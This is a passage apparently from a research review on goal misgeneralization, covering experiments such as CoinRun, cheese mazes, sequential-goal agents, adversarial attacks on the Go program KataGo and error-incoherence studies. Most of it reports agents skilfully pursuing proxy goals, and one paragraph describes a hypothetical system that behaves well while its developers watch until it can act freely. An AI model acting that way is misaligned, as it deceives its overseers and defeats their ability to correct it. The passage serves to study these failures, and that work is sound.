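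The experimenters changed only the length of the game. The agents caused the rest of the distribution shift themselves by getting rid of the monsters. Their goal had not completely failed, since their behavior fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. Agents trained on games of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

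**The tree game** has no separate test, because the agent keeps learning in the same small forest. It earns a point for each tree it chops. When fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

*r* = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log 11),

where *n* is the number of trees standing. With nine trees, the chance is about 0.29, so a new tree appears every three or four steps on average. With one tree it is about 0.09, or one new tree every twelve steps. With none it is one in a million.

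At first the agent was bad at chopping trees, so the forest stayed nearly full and chopping faster always earned more. Its experience therefore fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became good at chopping, it usually destroyed the whole forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when few were standing, and then to keep six or more. If the experimenters set the minimum chance of trees regrowing to zero, the trees never came back.

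This may be as much a failure of competence as of goals. The agent had never experienced a nearly empty forest, so it could not have known the consequences of chopping the last trees. An agent with the right goal but no knowledge of how trees grow back might have made the same mistake. The later recovery also shows that reward can correct a goal when the agent keeps learning and the damage is reversible.

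Shah and colleagues describe an example that involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 and asks the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked a needless question. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user had answered, even though its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

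The model has the skill, but "goal" is too strong a word for its habit, because it was continuing a text in which a question had always come before an answer. The example still shows that the problem can occur when the network's weights don't change and the only training is a few examples in a prompt.

The agent that follows its partner even into repeated penalties is the most persuasive of these cases, because other researchers built it for a different purpose and nobody set it up to fail this way. In training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent had to remember the order. It was also trained to predict the partner's position, but it earned no reward for following.

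The agent could observe the penalties, but it may not have had the skill to act on them. Its partners' routes had always been right in training, so it had never needed to stop following one. Its developers proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to imitate.

### A goal that an observer can read

In all the examples so far, the researchers inferred the learned goal from behaviour. Shah and colleagues also built a toy example in which the goal is written down as three numbers. An assistant learns how Alice chooses flights by finding weights for cost, stopovers and night flights, then books the flight with the highest weighted total. Alice's weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stopover and −3 for a night flight, so she prefers cheap, direct, daytime flights and cares most about avoiding stopovers.

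The assistant sees two of Alice's past choices. In one, she takes a direct night flight costing 7 over two flights with a stopover, a night flight costing 4 and a day flight costing 8. By her weights, the three flights score −10, −12 and −13. But weights of 1 on cost, −5 on stopovers and 2 on night flights also rank her choice first, with scores of 9, 1 and 3, and they fit her other choice too. An assistant with these weights has learned to avoid stopovers, but it wrongly infers that Alice likes expensive flights and night flights.

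Suppose Alice next has to choose between a direct day flight that costs 3 and a direct night flight that costs 9. With her weights, the flights score −3 and −12, so she wants the day flight. With the assistant's weights, they score 3 and 11, so it books the night flight, even though it compares flights correctly and the examples it learned from contained no errors.

Because the goal is explicit here, the assistant's behavior can't be explained as mere confusion or clumsiness. But the goal is explicit only because the designers decided in advance to give the system a separate goal, in the form of the weights, and a neural network may have no such part.

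### How far the results reach

Several teams have reproduced the CoinRun result, and it holds under different learning algorithms, so the weakest form of the asymmetry claim is secure. The experiments are much weaker evidence that goals fail first by default, because the researchers chose most of the shifts to separate a goal from a proxy. In a conference presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues compared moving the coin with changing the contrast of the CoinRun screen, which corrupts what the agent sees and leads to a capability failure. Whether competence outlasts the goal in CoinRun therefore depends on which change the experimenters make.

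The worlds are also small, with a few kinds of object, a few possible actions and one reward in each game. The agents have no use for planning months ahead or understanding who trained them, though some of the dangers people fear depend on these abilities. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that knows its developers would shut it down for misbehaving and therefore behaves well until it can act freely. By contrast, an agent that runs past a coin isn't hiding anything, and anyone watching can see the problem. But the small worlds also made correction easy, because the researchers knew exactly which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that a real system's training leaves countless features fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and developers are unlikely to think of them all.

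The inferred goals are also provisional, as the CoinRun agent showed when it walked through the wall. The published version adds a formal criterion, but it tests only whether behaviour is directed at a goal, not which goal. A loose notion of a goal also makes examples easy to find. Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary errors of image classifiers could count, such as a program that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. One could say that this program's goal is to detect rulers, but it does not appear to pursue anything, and calling the mistake a shortcut explains it just as well.

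Shah and colleagues propose a more systematic study that would vary, one at a time, features that stay fixed in training and count how often goal misgeneralization results. They also suggest measuring how this rate changes with system size. To test whether skills generalize further than goals, the study would also need to count the shifts that break an agent's skills and those that leave both skills and goal intact, since neither kind makes a memorable demonstration.

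## What determines which goal an agent learns

In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right all earned the agent full reward. Langosco and colleagues retrained the agent several times from different random starting points and saw the same wrong behaviour. If the reward alone shaped the agent's goal, the retrainings should have produced a mixture of the three, so something besides the reward must favour some goals over others that fit the training equally well.

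Calling an agent's goal arbitrary can mean that it need not match what the designers wanted, or that nobody can predict what it will be. The CoinRun agent's goal seems arbitrary only in the first sense. If the same is true of other agents, developers could foresee a wrong goal and train against it.

### Easy features and frequent proxies

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy can be easier because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the network's design makes prominent. It can also be easier because the agent encounters it more often than the reward, as with the keys one agent needed to open chests.

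The cheese maze experiments show that agents can learn to rely on an easy feature, such as location, even when going to the cheese would earn more reward. In the first experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. Later agents trained with the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner, which was enlarged in steps. Going straight to the corner would now sometimes miss the cheese, but agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. The penalty was mild, though, because the cheese was still somewhere near the corner.

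Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the same maze and also found that agents learned to go to a location. They suggest that location may be simpler to learn, that the cheese may not stand out in the image, or that the image may contain more cues about position than about objects. They did not test these explanations against each other.

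The evidence about frequency is weaker. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. If so, valuing keys may help an agent learn to open chests, and the wrong goal would be a by-product of efficient learning. But the keys experiment did not vary how often the agent encountered keys while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show that frequency was the cause.

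### Colour against shape

An agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. This looks like another case of an agent learning the easier feature, since colour is directly present in the pixels and a network has to work out shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test this explanation.

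The researchers first noticed that shrinking the images for the agent made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used a small maze without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. Their first agent still preferred the yellow gem.

They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the *random seed*, a number that sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. If these agents simply valued colour over shape, they should still have chosen the gem, since it was the only yellow object.

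The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. Only agents that rely on the green grid can still detect a green line, and the others go to the gem. The textured backgrounds were not spread evenly over the three grids, which may be why the red line had fared worse than the green one. With plain black backgrounds, the results for the two lines looked much more alike.

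If this account is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

In this maze, the outcome was partly arbitrary, because the random seed alone could change which object an agent preferred. Some preferences were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A developer who tests one agent may therefore learn little about the next one trained the same way.

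### One goal after another

Developers often train a system in several stages, each with its own objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how these stages combine. The agents learned to reach an object in small mazes that changed every time. The object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), giving 12 possible goals.

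The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent further on every red or black goal. This produced 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all. For a later part of the work, they added agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298. They tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal, and ran 100 mazes per pairing. The reward had never determined how an agent should choose between two such objects.

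The choices were nevertheless coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. They calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairings. In the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often 89.7% of the time.

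An agent can choose coherently between objects without vigorously pursuing a goal. The average object scored below the option of reaching nothing, so agents typically let the time run out instead of going to it. Agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more objects. In many pairings, therefore, the agent left unfamiliar objects alone, which is much less worrying than running skilfully to the wrong place.

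Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, but the particular shape or colour also mattered. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds.

Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Its preference for red already led it to the new goal, so it had little need to learn about the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that already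 expects food when a light comes on learns little about a sound later added to the light. As a result, reversing the order of two goals could change an agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

This seems to contradict the earlier maze result, where agents chose colour over shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known bias towards shape in convolutional networks, a type of network designed for images. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also differed in network size, image resolution, colours and shapes, and neither varied these one at a time. Both results fit the idea that agents learn whatever is most prominent to their network in the images it is given, but that idea is useful only if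 someone can predict what will be prominent.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method for doing this, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. It works as follows:

1. List the features an object can have: here, four colours and six shapes.
2. Give each simulated agent ten hidden numbers. A table of *saliences*, the same for all agents, converts them into a value for each feature. An object's value, *v*, is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.
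3. Calculate the chance that the agent reaches its goal object as *P* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*). The 1 stands for the option of reaching nothing.
4. Simulate training by adjusting the hidden numbers in 100 small steps, each of which increases *P* + *τh*(*P*). Here *h*(*P*) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and *τ* sets how much unpredictability the simulated agent keeps.
5. If there is a second stage, begin it with the numbers that the first stage produced.
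6. Predict the agent's choices between pairs of objects from their final values.

The gain from a small rise in *P* is 1 − *τv*, so training has no further effect once the goal's value reaches 1/*τ*. This stopping point produces the blocking effect. Suppose that all features are equally salient, all values start at 0 and *τ* is 0.5, so that training stops when the goal is worth 2. Each stage then divides the value still needed to reach 2 equally between the goal's colour and shape.

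| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 1 when its stage begins, because red is worth 1. Training needs to add only 1 more, split equally between red and the cross. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage acts on them. In the last row, the goals share no feature, so nothing blocks the second goal, and training in the reverse order would give the same values.

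Unequal saliences change how each stage divides the value. When Brown and Young fitted their model to the real agents, they got strengths of 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. An agent trained on a red diamond prefers red things because red has a higher strength than diamonds. The fitted table also allows for confusion between features, where training on one raises or lowers the value of another.

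The model has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly identified the preferred object in 79.0% of pairings that were not near-ties, counting only the mazes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. Guessing would get about half right. A broader measure, which also counts the mazes in which the agent reached neither object, gives 87.7%. Brown and Young calculated both figures on the same agents they had used to fit the settings, but the model's prediction error was almost the same on new agents (0.153) as on those agents (0.151). A model that assigns every outcome the same probability had an error of 0.368. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than this baseline did.

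A simpler version of the model that considered only the last stage of training did clearly worse, identifying the preferred object in 71.7% of pairings. Another that included both goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, with 78.6%. Training history therefore matters a good deal, but in these mazes the order of the stages explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

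All the agents used the same learning algorithm and type of network, and each had only one or two stages of training. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each combination of goals. They argue that the many similar combinations partly make up for this, but the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments that some of the remaining error may be due to chance. The method also needs a list of relevant features, which is easy to write for objects the researchers drew themselves but much harder for a system that learns its own concepts.

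### Inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the agents from the cheese maze, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. The paper found something more complicated than the single set of preferences that each agent so far has seemed to apply everywhere.

The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of roughly 5,000 test mazes, each of which had a decision square where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separated. Three distances together predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the path length from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square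 still mattered after controlling for path length, so the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in the image, even if walls made the route long.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues. An agent can therefore have both the intended goal and the proxy goal after training. Even if it goes to the cheese in a test, it may still have the goal of reaching the corner.

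They also found part of the mechanism in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In eleven of these channels, high numbers marked the cheese's position. To check whether these eleven channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the numbers in them with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

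Changing a single number out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a place the researchers had chosen, though places far from the route to the top right corner were harder targets. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this work to an agent with several targets, and reports that the network selects among them by marking regions of the maze rather than by developing specialised channels.

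These edits help test whether an agent has a goal separate from its skills or only a set of habits for reaching cheese. The researchers could move this network's target without retraining it, and the agent often still found its way there, so at least some of its skill was separate from its target.

### What corrects a wrong goal

If an agent learns the wrong goal because a prominent feature goes along with the intended one, training has to include cases where the two are separated. Other kinds of variety don't help. CoinRun's training levels already differed in layout, but the agent's goal improved greatly only when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some of them.

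Nait El Barj and Sautory trained a maze agent for two thirds of its planned training, then showed the language model GPT-4 some of its routes and asked how the goal might fail to carry over to other mazes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training did not separate the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 choose the better route in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a second model to predict these choices and used its scores as the reward for the rest of the agent's training, which took place in the original kind of maze.

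The agent did better in new mazes than one with ordinary training for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4, and about the same for the other three. When the cheese was always in the same place, the new reward made no difference, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were still the same thing in every training maze. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time. A supervisor may therefore be able to correct an agent's goal in a task that the supervisor can't do, although a fixed location is an unusually easy flaw to spot.

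Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose between two candidate rewards, so the choice did not depend on which feature was easier to learn. Their method also needs levels in which the two rewards lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for such levels automatically by looking for those with high regret. One of their methods stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, so it depends on levels that distinguish the rewards turning up by chance. Another also makes small random changes to the stored levels. When given the exact best possible score, this second method led to the intended goal in all three of their mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goal from the proxy. When no levels did, it could still succeed, but only if its changes could turn an ordinary level into one that separated them.

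A program that solved each maze provided the exact best possible scores. Without it, the method has to estimate them from the agent's own attempts. In the game with keys and chests, an agent rarely earns a high score by luck when there are few chests, so the estimates were too low and the most useful levels looked unimportant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also be better at finding situations that reveal which goal an agent has learned, so that the method would improve as the danger grows.

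### How arbitrary the goal is

These experiments are evidence against treating an agent's goal as a free parameter, as Soares does. Many goals were consistent with the reward, but agents of the same design mostly drifted in similar directions, and their training history predicted most of their clear preferences. When an agent learned the wrong goal in these small worlds, the cause was usually identifiable, and researchers who knew the cause could often correct the goal.

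Someone who accepts the asymmetry claim can agree with all of this and still worry. The CoinRun agents drifted in the same wrong direction every time. Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences only after watching 298 agents of the same design make choices in which mistakes did no harm. The developers of a very large system can't train hundreds of copies to see how their goals vary, and their only copy could have a one-in-500 oddity like the one Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

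The results weaken one argument for the claim, that an agent is unlikely to learn the intended goal because many goals fit its training. The likelihood depends on how prominent the intended goal is to that particular learner and on what the learner already valued. In a maze, the agent can learn to pursue either a patch of pixels, which is the intended goal, or a location. Maze experiments can't show how prominent human intentions are to a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about them before it receives any reward.

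## Off-distribution failures that were incompetence

The CoinRun and maze agents pursued the wrong thing while still playing well, partly because researchers had chosen changes to the environment that left the agents' skills intact. Other systems, some of them far stronger, have failed in unfamiliar situations because they could no longer do the task. These failures are evidence against the idea that competence always carries over. But to classify a failure this way, an observer must be able to tell lost skill from skilful pursuit of a wrong goal.

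### A test for goal-directed behaviour

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what a system does. In one, the system is an *agent* that chooses its moves to reach some goal. In the other, it is a *device* that reacts to what it observes by a fixed rule, as a thermostat does. Let *τ* be the record of one run, meaning the sequence of situations and moves. The two explanations give this record the probabilities

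*A*(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) × *η*(*R*), summed over the possible goals *R*, and

*D*(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) × *η*(*d*), summed over the possible rules *d*.

Here *η* is how likely each goal or rule is before anyone has watched the system, and *p* is the chance that a system with that goal or rule would produce the run. *A* and *D* are therefore averages of *p*, weighted by *η*. Langosco and colleagues call them the agent mixture and the device mixture.

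Under their Definition 2.1, a system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the new environment and *A* is greater than *D*, on average, for its runs there. If the reward is low but *D* is greater, the system has lost its capability. An observer can also rank the candidate goals, because the probability of a goal *R* given a run *τ* is proportional to *p*(*τ* | *R*) × *η*(*R*).

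The team checked this definition in a simulated 20-by-20 grid, where the only moves are up, down, left and right. Every accessible square was equally likely beforehand to be the goal. They assumed that a goal-seeker usually makes the best move but sometimes a random one, and averaged over every possible rate of random moves. A device could react only to the kind of square just ahead of it, such as a wall or an empty square. The team then generated four kinds of run. In the table, a lower number in the third or fourth column means the explanation fits better.

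| Run | What the system does | −log *A* | −log *D* | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Takes the shortest path to a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | Takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost skill | Starts somewhere new and moves at random unless it crosses the one path it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
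| Robust | Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the wrong-goal run, the two numbers are natural logarithms that differ by 15.9, so the run is about eight million times as likely under the goal-seeking explanation as under the fixed-rule explanation. Having to pick one target among up to 400 squares lowers the run's probability under the goal-seeking explanation by a factor of up to 400, but the target then predicts nearly every step. In the lost-skill run, the system wanders at random, so no target predicts its steps well enough to make up for that reduction.

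The definition passed its test, but the test was easy because the team wrote the rules behind these runs by hand to imitate clean examples of each behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful list of possible goals is hard to write. For example, an agent that skilfully patrolled the edge of the grid would not fit any single target square, so the definition might misclassify it as a device.

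### Whether the system could have done what its designers wanted

Shah and colleagues also require that the system could still achieve the intended goal, which depends on what a little tuning can make it do. For their flight-booking assistant, tuning means changing its three weights. The assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because changing the weights could make it do so, but no setting could make it choose the journey with the fewest daytime flights, since it doesn't record that feature.

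This condition can change how a failure is classified. Suppose the coin in a CoinRun level lies on a high ledge, and reaching it takes a kind of jump that no training level required. The agent runs past the ledge and skilfully reaches the end of the level. It earns nothing and its behaviour is clearly purposeful, so the failure would count as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1. If brief retraining could not teach the agent the jump, Shah and colleagues would class the failure as a loss of capability. Their classification seems more useful here, since an agent whose goal was the coin would have failed too.

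For some systems, neither criterion gives a clear answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing only wolf pictures that had snow in them. The program then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues say that one could describe its goal as detecting snow, which it does well. But one could equally say that it never learned to recognize wolves. Retraining doesn't settle the matter, because if fifty pictures of wolves on grass corrected the program, it might have had the ability all along or learned it quickly from the new pictures.

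Skill and goal are hard to separate in image classification, because knowing what to look for is most of the skill. They can be separated more cleanly in reinforcement learning, where skill roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment responds to actions, and the goal to what the agent is trying to bring about. Langosco and colleagues give this as a reason to study the problem in agents.

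### New levels of a familiar game

Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2019), who made the Procgen games, wrote in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that game-playing agents commonly overfit, meaning they learn the details of their training levels instead of how to play. An agent trained on a small number of levels can score well on those and much worse on others.

This gap arises without a distribution shift in the usual sense, because the same program generates the training and test levels. The agents lost much of their skill on new levels of the same kind, although training on more levels narrows the gap.

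### Superhuman Go programs

Strong agents can lose skill too. Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays it far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and it picks moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches for each move.

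In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the network's internal numbers. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

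The team found two weaknesses. When KataGo played without search, an early adversary tricked it into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. A new adversary learned to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring in one move. KataGo failed to save the stones even though it had time. More search only reduced the adversary's win rate from 95.7% at 4,096 visits per move to 72% at ten million. Human experts copied the trick and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

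Misjudging the position explains KataGo's blunders better than any goal does. Even a goal like "beat opponents who play like me" wouldn't be served by them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes an attack in which KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions then blocks the recapture. Even without this rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing.

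These games also show a flaw in Definition 2.1. KataGo plays purposefully and loses, which is all the definition literally requires for goal misgeneralization. The accompanying informal description is better because it also requires the agent to appear to pursue a reward other than the intended one.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions with rings of stones to a small fraction of its training games. The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to find KataGo's weaknesses, then trained KataGo against it. They also built a strong Go program on a transformer network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

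| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions added to training, later version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
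| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. Training on ring positions made KataGo unbeatable by the original adversary, and after nine rounds the outside adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any attack that stays fixed. But the defended programs did not generalize to variants that look almost the same to a human player. People who know the trick can easily explain to a novice how to avoid it.

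Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may never explore positions with rings of stones, so it may settle on a way of judging whether stones are safe that fails for rings. If so, the training that made KataGo competent was too narrow, despite its enormous number of games.

The adversaries searched for positions in which KataGo would fail, so their success doesn't show how often it would fail in the same way in ordinary new situations. KataGo still beats human opponents who don't know the trick. The Go results therefore show that a superhuman system can still lack skill in parts of its own field, but they provide little evidence about its average performance.

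### Language-model agents on unfamiliar tasks

Language models have much broader training than a Go program, so they are a better test of whether skills generalize. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (4 billion parameters) to do household tasks in a simulation, which it controls through text. They used reinforcement learning on four types of task, then tested the resulting agents on new examples of those types and on two types left out of training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

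| Type of task | In training | Prompting only | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Meta-reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine an object under a light | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean an object and put it away | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat an object and put it away | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool an object and put it away | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
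| Put two objects somewhere | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded on only 58.1% and 36.0% of tasks of the two unseen types. These figures exaggerate the failure to generalize, because the model was also weak at these tasks before training. The fairest comparison is between heating and cooling, which need nearly the same steps and on which the untrained model did about equally well. Training raised the success rate by about 42 points for heating but only 15 for cooling. So a good part of the gain carried over to cooling, but most of it did not, even though the two tasks are similar.

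A success rate doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent that wandered around the kitchen had lost its skill, but one that competently heated an egg it should have cooled had the wrong goal. To use this result against the asymmetry claim, someone would need to sort the failures into these two groups.

Meta-reinforcement learning, the method in the last column, trains an agent to learn from its own attempts. The agent gets up to three tries at a task and writes itself a note after each failure. Training also credits an early try with 0.6 of the reward from the next try and 0.36 of the reward from the one after that, so a failed first try can still earn reward if it reveals what to do next. This raised the success rate on cooling from 58.1% to 81.0%. Both methods trained on the same number of runs, though meta-reinforcement learning took about twice as long. The result fits Byrnes's view that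 competence generalizes to new situations mainly through the ability to find things out, since training that ability helped on tasks the agent had never practised.

Larger models have recently improved much faster on unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules players must discover without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

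All this happened in about six months, so a skill failure may reflect the date of the test more than a lasting limit. But the rise may have happened because the models got better at games unlike any they trained on, or because developers trained them on more games of this kind, which would have made the test less unfamiliar.

The 62.7% also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models. On the same day, Astra, the same model, scored 99.9% with another harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. By Shah and colleagues' standard, if changing the surrounding software is enough to bring out a skill, the model was already capable of it, and part of its apparent incompetence came from the test.

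### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A wrong goal should push a system's mistakes in the same direction every time, while a confused system should make different mistakes on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to measure which kind of failure dominates. They gave the same task to the same model at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

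error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose a question has several options and the model picks option B whenever it is wrong. Error here is the squared distance between the model's choice and the right answer, each written as a vector with a 1 for that option and a 0 for every other option.

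| How often the model is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a different formula, based on the probabilities the model gave to each option, but found the same pattern with squared error. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. They tested three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3, a family of open models.

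Errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study, because neither difficulty nor accuracy can explain the difference.

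Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The invented example suggests that part of this second trend may just reflect larger models starting to get some hard questions right. When there is only one tempting wrong answer, error-incoherence is the share of correct answers, so a small model that always fails a hard question looks coherent, and a larger model that sometimes gets it right looks less so.

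In an experiment that bears directly on the asymmetry claim, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others. After training, each model had to find the lowest point on its own, starting each step where its last one had ended. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it through a long sequence of steps.

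That is the opposite order from the one the asymmetry claim predicts. But the models saw only correct demonstrations of a single objective, and no proxy matched that objective in training and then diverged from it later, so the models had little opportunity to learn the wrong goal. The researchers similarly believe that their main experiments contained no meaningful reward misspecification. They worry that where the training objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrink.

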